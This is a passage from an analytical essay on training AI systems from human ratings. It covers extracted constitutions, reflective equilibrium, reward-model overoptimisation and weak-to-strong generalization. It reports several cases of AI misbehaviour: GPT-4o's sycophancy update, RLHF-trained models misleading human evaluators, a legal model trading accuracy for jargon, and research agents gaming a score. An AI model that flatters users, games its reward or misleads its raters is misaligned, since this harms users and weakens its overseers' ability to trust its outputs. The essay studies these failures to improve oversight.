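The researchers then tried two repairs. First, they asked crowdworkers to correct Delphi's answers to about 78,000 queries from the public demonstration, many about race, gender and other identities. Training on the corrections cut the disagreement rate from 1.3% to 0.7%. The second repair, Delphi-Hybrid, adds ten moral rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill". The system breaks a situation into parts, collects judgments on each part from Delphi and from the rules, marks the contradictions, and calculates which judgments to discard so that the rest fit together best. Delphi-Hybrid was 3.7 percentage points more accurate than Delphi on provocative questions, like whether genocide is acceptable if it creates jobs, but 2.0 points less accurate on the Norm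 Bank.

Delphi-Hybrid is the closest of these systems to Rawls, since it allows a readable rule to override the crowd. But it settles each conflict by calculation, whereas Rawls would have put the conflict to the judges. The accuracy figures alone can't show whether that two-point fall counts for or against the rule. If crowdworkers saw the cases behind it and agreed that the rule was right, the fall would count in the rule's favour. If they stood by their verdicts after discussion, the rule might be too crude.

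### Extracting principles from ratings

Another approach is to look for readable principles in ratings that people have already given. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, proposed a method for this. Constitutional AI starts with written principles and produces preferences, and their method runs in the other direction:

1. A language model reads each comparison, with the choice that the rater made, and proposes rules that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
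2. Software groups similar rules and keeps one from each group.
3. The language model applies each remaining rule to the comparisons and records which answer the rule favours, or that the rule does not apply.
4. Software drops rules that do more harm than good in predicting the raters' choices, and those that apply to fewer than a tenth of the comparisons. It keeps the best few as the "constitution".

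To check the result, the researchers gave a language model the constitution and asked it to predict choices it had not seen. Language models already agree with most human raters without being given any principles, so accurate predictions alone don't show that the constitution helped. A constitution made almost no difference to the model's accuracy on AlpacaEval, a set of 648 comparisons. The researchers therefore reversed every label, as if each rater had preferred the answer they actually rejected. Without a constitution, the model matched only 27% of the reversed choices. With a constitution extracted from 65 of them, it matched 66%. On the full dataset, the figures were 34% and 61%. The extracted rules contained information about the choices, though they missed a good deal.

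The most useful output may be the rules that nobody would defend. Raters in both Chatbot Arena and PRISM chose the answer that was "overly lengthy and lacks brevity" about 57% of the time, and this rule applied to nearly every comparison. A reward model could learn that tendency without anyone noticing. Once written down, it fails Rawls's test of open criticism, and the developer has a reason to correct for it. Similarly, a rule like "choose the answer that praises the user's plan" would be much easier to reject than a fitted gap of 0.405.

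Findeis and colleagues warn that the rules only correlate with the choices and may not be what the raters had in mind. This limits their attempt to find out why people chose as they did, but it matters less for Rawls, because an explication does not have to give the causes of the verdicts. They also warn that very different constitutions can explain the same data equally well. A developer who relies only on how well a constitution matches the data cannot choose between them, but judges who can read both can discuss which one to accept.

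### How much the extracted rules leave out

Later work has improved the method only modestly. *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment* (2025) reports a version that beat the original in every setting, though it still had difficulty capturing subtle preferences. Giving a model the extracted constitution did not clearly make it better at following instructions. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, tested the approach on three datasets with six combinations of models. A language model given the extracted principles matched 64.5% of held-out choices, compared with 50% expected by chance. After the researchers filtered out weak principles and rewrote vague ones, it matched 65.5%. Some of the shortfall must come from inconsistent raters, whose choices no set of principles could match.

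More importantly, they found that a list of principles does not determine a verdict. Suppose the list includes "prefer honest answers" and "prefer encouraging answers". On the business plan these rules favour different answers, and the list does not specify which rule takes priority. Clifford and colleagues compared having a language model read the whole list and choose an answer with giving each principle one vote and taking the majority. The two methods agreed on only 73.4% of comparisons, or 78.4% after the rewriting. Different language models also interpreted the same principle differently. When two models both judged that a principle applied, they agreed on which answer it favoured 73.0% of the time, whereas a model agreed with itself about 80.5% of the time.

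These principles lead to different verdicts in about a quarter of cases, depending on who or what applies them, so they fall well short of an explication. They leave out whatever decides which principle takes priority, which is inside the language model, where people cannot read or criticise it. A developer who publishes a constitution therefore publishes only part of the standard the system follows. People can at least inspect the voting method, which after the rewriting matched 64.6% of choices, almost as many as the language model did.

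### Ratings that cannot test the rulebook

A further limit of extraction is that finding a principle in the ratings shows only that the principle is there. Findeis and colleagues tested their method on 30 artificial comparisons built from three arbitrary rules: prefer cats to dogs, green to blue, and lemon ice cream to raspberry. They also tested it on a set that rewarded false, useless and impolite answers. The method often recovered rules close to the ones they had used, as it should. Likewise, if a company tells its raters to prefer candour and then extracts "prefer candour" from their ratings, it has only recovered its own instruction.

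For this reason, Rawls excluded verdicts that come from consciously applying a principle. Some instructed raters will still use their own judgment, though, and we can estimate how much evidence their verdicts provide. Suppose raters follow the candour guideline in 80% of comparisons and judge for themselves in the other 20%. In that 20%, they choose the candid answer 70% of the time if it is better and 40% of the time if it isn't.

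| | Candid answer is better | Candid answer is worse | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater chooses the candid answer | 94% | 88% | 1.07 |
| Rater chooses the other answer | 6% | 12% | 0.5 |

If the probability that candour is better starts at 50%, a vote for candour raises it only to 52%. A vote against candour lowers it to 33%, the same drop as if the rater had never seen the guideline. Almost all the evidence about whether the guideline is right therefore comes from raters who depart from it. A developer who checks raters for compliance would discard those votes as mistakes. Some of them will be mistakes, and careless clicks would weaken the evidence, so the developer has to ask the dissenters for their reasons.

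An AI judge that follows a constitution makes the problem worse, because a judge that never departs from its instructions gives no evidence about them. Dropping the constitution would not make its verdicts independent. Findeis and colleagues suggest that language models agree with AlpacaEval's raters because the models' training already included very similar preferences. When such a model agrees with human raters, it may be repeating what it learned from earlier raters. The repaired version of Delphi has a mild form of the same weakness, since the crowdworkers saw Delphi's answer to each question before deciding whether to correct it. People who see a plausible answer first are likely to accept it more often than they should.

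Rulebooks are still useful. If a developer already has good grounds for a policy, training needs raters or AI judges who apply it consistently. Their disagreements also show where the policy is unclear. But to find out whether the policy is right, the developer needs a separate group of people who judge some of the same cases without seeing it. These should be new recruits, since a rater who has enforced candour for a year may prefer it out of habit. If nearly all of the new group reject what the policy recommends in some kind of case, that is evidence against the policy that instructed raters would not have supplied, however many there were.

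### Revising in both directions

Suppose the developer has adopted the principle about telling people unwelcome facts. The new group considers a user who asks whether her business plan is any good just before she goes on stage to present it. Nearly all of them think the chatbot should wait until afterwards to explain the flaws. If they still think so after discussion, the developer should amend the principle, perhaps by adding that the chatbot should tell people such facts when they can use them. The principle can also lead raters to correct their verdicts. Some of the 60 who preferred praise may change their minds when they see that they would never excuse the seller of the rotten ladder.

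This mutual revision leads to what Rawls later called reflective equilibrium. In 1979 the philosopher Norman Daniels distinguished a narrow version, which adjusts verdicts and principles to each other, from a wide version that also includes background theories, such as theories of the person or of how society works. Brophy (2025), in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, explains why background theories matter. Verdicts and principles might fit together only because both express the same prejudice. A background theory can expose this if its support comes largely from outside those verdicts and principles, a condition Daniels called the independence constraint. For example, if psychologists showed that people rate praise highly whether or not they believe it, their finding would count against the 60 votes without depending on anyone's view about how chatbots should treat users.

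Brophy argues that developers have unintentionally arrived at something like this process. He compares a model's initial training text to raw moral intuitions, and human ratings to considered judgments because developers have filtered them. The trained model's behaviour corresponds to the principles, and the constitution and other guidelines correspond to background theories. Repeated rounds of training and red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, correspond to the search for equilibrium.

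The comparison is useful as a list of what developers would have to add, but it is too generous as a description. Raters are often in a hurry, and filtering their ratings for quality does not by itself meet Rawls's conditions for considered judgments. A model's behaviour is not a principle that anyone can read and reject. The constitution is the weakest part of the analogy. Brophy's table puts constitutional principles, or drafts of them, under all three of considered judgments, principles and background theories. But a document that the developer wrote to express certain values cannot also provide the independent check on those values that Daniels wanted.

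Brophy concedes that designers, not the model, do the reflecting, and that they usually aim at safe behaviour rather than justified moral belief. His main complaint is that constitutions tend to be fixed. Training changes the model to fit the constitution, but surprising cases rarely lead developers to revise the constitution to fit better judgment. A developer can rewrite the document between models, but it matters whether they do so because people judged a case differently on reflection or because of bad press.

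Brophy proposes a score for how well a model's judgments, its constitution and various ethical theories fit together, with people reviewing the constitution when the score stays low. The review is a good idea, but the score would depend heavily on which model computed it, because models often disagree about what a single principle implies. Training on the score, as his phrase "moral loss function" suggests, would also risk over-optimisation, and a developer could raise the score by deleting every judgment that didn't fit.

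Language models might be more useful as assistants to the people who do the revising. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, suggests that they can compare principles, produce counterexamples and point out inconsistent judgments, but warns that they may also offer polished reconciliations where people still disagree. A developer using a model this way would do better to ask it for cases that divide people than for wording everyone can accept.

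### Who may overrule a verdict

Neuman holds that preferences are evidence about how an AI system should behave but not the final standard, and anyone who accepts the evidential reading will agree. But then someone has to decide when to override that evidence, and in practice it is usually the developer.

In Rawls's 1951 account, judges overrule their own verdict when they find a conflicting principle more convincing. Nobody can overrule them simply because of their position. The developer's job is to show the judges where their verdicts conflict with the principles.

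Companies rarely have time for such discussions on every question, and some judgments should not wait for them. If most of a pool of raters thought that poor people had no right to own property, few people would want a developer to hold discussions before refusing to train on that view. Jiang and colleagues overruled their crowd with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. This is a better ground than staff disagreement, because the Declaration has much wider support than a research team's views and existed long before Delphi. But it does not settle most of what a chatbot has to decide, such as how frank to be about a business plan.

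Talat and colleagues raise a problem that Rawls did not face in 1951, when nobody was proposing to automate the verdicts. A crowdworker can answer for her own judgment, but once a system has combined it with a million others, no particular person is responsible for the system's answers. They argue that people need to be able to contest such verdicts. To allow this, a developer has to record which principle overrode which verdicts, and why, and let raters and users object. An objection that turns out to be right is a new considered judgment, and the principle must be checked against it.

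Sometimes the raters will not change their minds. Suppose the developer shows all 60 the figures, the loan and the case of the rotten ladder, and 45 of them come to favour candour. The other 15 are calm and well informed, and still think that encouragement is kinder. Rawls required acceptance by all or nearly all competent judges, and 85 out of a hundred falls just short of that. The developer may reasonably train toward candour, and should report the 15 who disagreed. If only five of the 60 had changed their minds, the developer could still refuse to train the system to flatter. But they would then be relying on their own moral judgment against that of most of the people they had asked, and should not describe the result as what human feedback taught the system.

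## Limiting how hard a system is trained against the learned reward

Suppose the developer fits a new reward model after 85 of the hundred raters have come to prefer the candid answer. On comparisons held back from fitting, the model usually gives the higher score to the answer people prefer. The developer still has to decide how hard to train the system to raise that score. Training will lead the system to write answers that score unusually well, and evidence from the ordinary answers the raters judged can be a poor guide to whether people would prefer these.

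### Why the best-scoring answer disappoints

Suppose a reward model's score for an answer is the answer's real quality plus an error, and that quality and error are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This is a decent reward model, since it scores the better of two random answers higher 75% of the time. Its errors average zero, so a check on a random sample would find no bias.

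Now the system writes 100 answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-n sampling. The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 2.51 on average. The scores have a standard deviation of √2, so the best score averages 2.51 × 1.414 = 3.55. Quality and error vary equally, so on average each contributes half of that score, or 1.77. Choosing by quality directly would have given an average quality of 2.51.

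If the error's standard deviation is 2, the scores have a standard deviation of √5, and the best of 100 is about 5.6. Quality accounts for only a fifth of the variance in scores, so the chosen answer's quality is about 1.1. Selecting with the worse reward model produces a higher score but a worse answer, so a developer who looked only at the score would prefer the worse model.

Errors in the learned reward cancel out in a random sample of answers, but choosing the highest-scoring answers also selects for large errors in their favour. Reinforcement learning changes the system gradually instead of picking answers from a batch, but it also favours high-scoring answers, whether they are good or overrated.

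Still, quality in this example rises with the score, only more slowly. With 10,000 answers to choose from, the best-scoring one has an average quality of 2.72. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove that expected quality always rises with the score if quality and error are independent and normal, so it can fall only if one of those assumptions fails.

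### What makes quality fall

A rare bad answer may score very well. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a system that gives one of three answers to a prompt. Two appear 49% of the time each, with true acceptability of 0.9 and 0.6, and the reward model ranks them correctly. The third appears 2% of the time and has an acceptability of only 0.4, but it gets the highest score because the reward model also rewards a superficial feature. For the business plan, the third answer might be praise backed by invented sales figures.

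If the developer draws several answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the results improve at first, because the 0.9 answer beats the 0.6 answer. With more draws, the rare answer nearly always appears and gets the highest score.

| Answers drawn | Average quality when score = quality + error | Average acceptability with one rare bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
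| 20 | 1.32 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 0.47 |

The two columns use different scales, so only the trends are comparable. By 20 draws, the selected answers are slightly worse than unselected ones. A rater who read 50 ordinary answers would expect to see the bad answer only once.

Quality can also fall because training produces answers unlike any the raters compared. Gao and colleagues report seeing this with length. If longer answers were always better among those the raters saw, the reward model may learn that longer is better without limit, and training will then produce answers that are far too long. A capable system might also manipulate the reward model deliberately. Gao and colleagues did not think their 2022 models could do this, and they warn that their results might not hold for systems that can.

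Optimizing an imperfect score does not always reduce true quality. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that a reward model still ranks answers perfectly if it overrates them all by the same amount. The paper also summarises work by Khalaf and colleagues (2025), who found that as optimization increases, true quality can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. The outcome depends on whether the reward model's errors favour answers that training can produce more of, which its accuracy on ordinary comparisons does not show.

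### Measuring the rise and fall

Developers had often noticed the effect, but Gao and colleagues were the first to measure it systematically. To avoid paying for many human judgments, they replaced the raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as true quality. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels, optimised a language model against each, and used the gold model to track the quality of its answers.

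The gold score rose, peaked and then fell while the small model's score went on rising. For best-of-n sampling, the improvement in the gold score follows the formula

R = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the outputs have moved from what the system originally wrote. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The constant α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how fast the damage builds up. Quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to its starting level at twice that distance. Reinforcement learning produced a similar curve, with β log d in place of βd. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were hardly better than chance.

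The experiment measures only the errors that a small model makes in copying its judge. If the judge itself scores flattery highly, a perfect copy would train the system to flatter, and the gold score would rise throughout training. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this second source of over-optimisation, which includes raters choosing answers that only appear to match what they want. Their curves therefore probably understate the problem for a developer with fallible raters.

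Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how far a developer should go with a given number of comparisons. They show that the greatest achievable improvement grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on the KL divergence. If K is much smaller than log M, the developer is wasting data. If K is much larger, the extra optimisation brings no further gain and risks making the system worse. In tests with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the predicted dependence on M accounted for 97 to 99% of the variation in peak quality, and about 95% when noise reversed a third of the verdicts.

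Extra data helps slowly under this law. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only about 40%. The theory also assumes that verdicts follow quality apart from random noise, so it does not account for a bias that raters share. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the theory with human preferences.

Quality sometimes falls almost immediately. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes training a legal-reasoning model against a score that stands in for accuracy. Between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, the score rose from −0.350 to −0.088 while accuracy on 84 held-out examples fell from 50% to 33%. By the end, on a set of 320 examples, the model got 141 wrong that it had previously got right, and got only four right that it had previously got wrong. Its answers were longer and had more citations and legal jargon.

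At step 45 the KL divergence was only about 0.007, whereas Gao and colleagues pushed best-of-n sampling to about 10. The two papers may calculate KL divergence differently, but a developer can't take a safe limit from one system and apply it to another.

### When the standard is in dispute

In these experiments, researchers have a measure of quality, even if it is only a larger reward model. On moral questions, people dispute what the measure should be, so a fall in measured quality is harder to interpret.

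In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 scenarios in which a self-driving car cannot avoid a collision and has to keep its course, swerve left or swerve right. A codebook gave the utilitarian answer, the action that hits the fewest pedestrians. Two people from a college population who had not studied ethical theory compared pairs of outcomes and chose the more ethical one. The researchers fitted a reward model to these choices, gave it 70% of the weight in the total reward, and trained a driving policy for two million steps.

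The learned reward levelled off while utility as the stated theory defines it kept falling. The trained system gave the utilitarian answer in 42.5% of test scenarios. It never swerved left, although swerving left was the utilitarian answer in half of the 200 scenarios. Without the human feedback, the system peaked at 90.3%.

The paper gives two explanations for the fall in utility that are hard to reconcile. In one place it says that the reward model overfitted to noise in the raters' choices. Elsewhere it says that the model faithfully learned a real preference, because the raters favoured self-sacrifice over minimising casualties. The first explanation implies that training distorted the raters' views, whereas the second implies that training worked as intended and the raters were not utilitarians. In that case, the fall was a loss only if utilitarianism is right about these cases, just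 as the effect of the compliments was a bias only if the user was better off without them.

The 90.3% does not settle this either, because it shows only that a system can learn a rule it is trained on, not that the rule is right. Two raters are also too few to support the paper's conclusion that training on feedback teaches ethics "as humans live it". The experiment does show that a developer who has a stated theory and a set of ratings should compare them during training, because the learned reward alone gave no sign that they had diverged.

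### An update that users liked

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model that most people used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* notes that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

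The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. This is the company's own early assessment, and because it made several changes at once, outsiders can't tell how much the clicks contributed.

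Before launching the update, OpenAI gave it to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But that trial largely measured approval, which the new reward had trained the model to win, so it could hardly have exposed the problem. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process and had to weigh the testers' impressions against good test results. It launched the update, and later called this "the wrong call".

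OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and that is probably still true of most answers. But users' ratings became a worse guide to answer quality when the company also used them as a training target.

### When approval stops being evidence

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how training a model on human approval affects the people who give it. They trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to solve programming problems, both tasks with known right answers. One of the reward models was trained on public votes from Chatbot Arena. They then paid 45 people to judge whether outputs were correct, allowing three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program.

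Training raised the share of outputs that people approved by between 6 and 14 percentage points but barely improved correctness. In the reading task, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with the other. In programming, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. In one of the reading settings, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time after training, which is worse than guessing at random between the two possible answers.

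The evaluators spent at least as long on the trained models' outputs, so they were not trying less hard. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often. The cause was therefore the reward, not reinforcement learning in general.

Training a system against the learned reward can change the rater's likelihood ratio, which is the rate at which she approves right answers divided by the rate at which she approves wrong ones. Suppose an evaluator approves 70% of right answers both before and after the system is trained. Before training she also approves 41% of wrong answers, so her ratio is 1.7, and her approval raises the probability that an answer is right from 50% to 63%. After training she approves 65% of wrong answers, so her ratio is 1.08, and her approval raises that probability only from 50% to 52%. She may be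 as careful and honest as before, but her ratio depends on the kind of output she judges, and training has changed the outputs. The developer's old evidence about her therefore no longer applies, however well the developer collected it.

Wen and colleagues could detect this because both tasks have an answer key. A developer who trains on judgments of candour or kindness has no answer key and could easily mistake the same rise in approval for progress.

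### Whether a system can be better than its raters

A student can outperform its teacher, so a system trained on people's verdicts may not be limited to matching them. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, showed this with a small language model in place of human raters. They taught the small model a task, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. They scored the large model from 0, if it did no better than the small one, to 1, if it did as well as it would have with correct labels. For example, if the small model is right 60% of the time and the large model would be right 80% of the time with correct labels, a large model that is right 70% of the time scores 0.5.

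A GPT-4-level student with a GPT-2-level supervisor typically scored about 0.5 on language tasks, including some about ethics. Rewarding the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the labels, raised this to nearly 0.8. On the task closest to training on ratings, predicting which of ChatGPT's answers people prefer, students usually scored only about 0.1.

The student can do better than its supervisor because it has already learned a lot. The supervisor's labels mainly have to show it which task to perform, which *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes as eliciting latent knowledge. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) adds that the student and supervisor may have learned different things, so a 60% accurate student can reach 75% accuracy by learning from a 70% accurate supervisor.

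Students also copy their supervisors' mistakes. Burns and colleagues found that students' rate of agreement with their supervisors was often higher than the supervisors' accuracy, which is possible only if the students had learned some of the errors. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often rose early in training and then dropped before it had seen all the labels once. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites similar evidence that adding more of the supervisor's labels can eventually remove the student's advantage.

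This is a problem for a developer whose raters like praise. A student can imitate a steady preference for compliments much more easily than haphazard mistakes, so a strong system will probably learn that preference, even if it already knows enough to recognise the flaw in the business plan.

Later work has improved the scores. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used nine AI agents to search for better training methods. On a set of preferences about chatbot answers, two human researchers scored 0.23 after a week, while the agents scored 0.97 after five days. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, but brought no significant improvement on the much larger Claude Sonnet 4. The agents also tried to game the measure. On mathematics problems, one found that the most common answer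 was usually right and had the student choose it, ignoring the teacher.

### What counts as an improvement

Each of these scores relies on labels that did not come from the supervisor. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, show that such labels are necessary, at least for a simple kind of learner. They construct two possible worlds in which the supervisors' labels and everything the students learn from them are identical, and only the truth differs. In one world, a student that learns from a given supervisor has a squared error 1 higher than the supervisor's, and in the other its error is 3 lower. No amount of unlabelled data can show which world the developer is in, but a modest number of correct labels can, because they only have to settle the few points on which the two worlds differ.

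A system can be better than its raters on Firth's definition or on the evidential reading, but not if the majority of raters defines what is better. The evidential reading describes the experiments most naturally. On that reading, the supervisor's labels are fallible evidence of something else, and the student is better if it is right about that more often than the supervisor.

Relying on something other than human ratings requires care when the subject is morality. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) goes further than Burns and colleagues by removing the supervisor. Its method trains a model on its own labels, chosen to be consistent with one another, and on several tasks it did better than training on crowdworkers' labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) applied the method to moral judgments and produced a reward model that was 71.3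 to 75.4% accurate, close to one trained on human labels.

But the test came from the Norm Bank, the collection of crowdworkers' judgments behind Delphi. Accuracy there means agreement with crowdworkers, so a model with better moral judgment than theirs would lose marks wherever it avoided their mistakes. The same is true of any student scored on people's preferences about chatbots. To show that a system is better than its raters on a moral question, a developer needs a standard that those raters did not set, such as clear cases, known facts or principles that have survived open criticism.

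### What the developer has to do

A developer should first state which cases the evidence covers. Ratings of replies about small business plans support training on such replies, but not on replies to someone in despair over a bankruptcy. *Trust Functions* (2026) notes that errors in a weak teacher's labels often grow when the examples change. The developer should also limit how far training may move the system's outputs from those the raters judged. Aouad and colleagues propose a law for how this limit should grow with the number of comparisons, but results from the legal-reasoning model show that the developer has to find the actual figure by testing the system itself.

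The developer then needs fresh verdicts on the new outputs, especially those with the highest scores. The developer also has to repeat the tests with clear cases. For each plainly hopeless business plan, the developer should have the partly trained system write its most persuasive encouragement and check whether raters still reject it. If raters accept more of these answers than they did before training, their approval has become weaker evidence and the developer should give it less weight.

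Fitting a new reward model to the fresh verdicts also helps delay the fall in quality. In Gao and colleagues' formula, dividing the same amount of training into k rounds raises the final quality by β·d·log k. Each doubling of the number of rounds therefore adds the same gain, so each added round helps less than the one before. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes work by Wolf and colleagues that also found smaller gains in later rounds. New verdicts from the same people will not remove a bias that those people share.

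Before training begins, the developer should write down a stopping rule that doesn't depend on the score or on approval. Burns and colleagues found that, on language tasks, stopping when the student did best on correct labels recovered 10 percentage points more of the gap than stopping when it did best on the supervisor's labels. A developer could stop when performance on clear cases drops while the score is still rising. Detecting such a drop can take hundreds of cases. If the share of right answers falls from 80% to 70% between two separate sets of 100 cases, the drop is only about 1.6 standard errors and could easily be chance. With 400 cases in each set, it is about 3.3 standard errors. The developer should also hold back some clear cases until the end, because using cases to decide when to stop makes them a target too.

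Some checks must not depend on anyone's approval. A developer can check whether a reply about a business plan mentions that the costs exceed the sales, and whether the system assesses the same plan differently when the user says a stranger wrote it. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its launch process and promised that testers' doubts could block a launch even when users' reactions look good.

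Checks like these catch false statements and favouritism more easily than bad moral judgment. To catch the latter, the developer could show people a plain description of what a reply did instead of the reply itself. A description such as "It told a user to borrow money for a business whose costs exceed its sales" contains no compliments, so the reply's charm cannot influence the verdict. The description still has to be fair. If people disapprove of the conduct as described but approve of the reply itself, the developer has good reason to stop training toward that approval.
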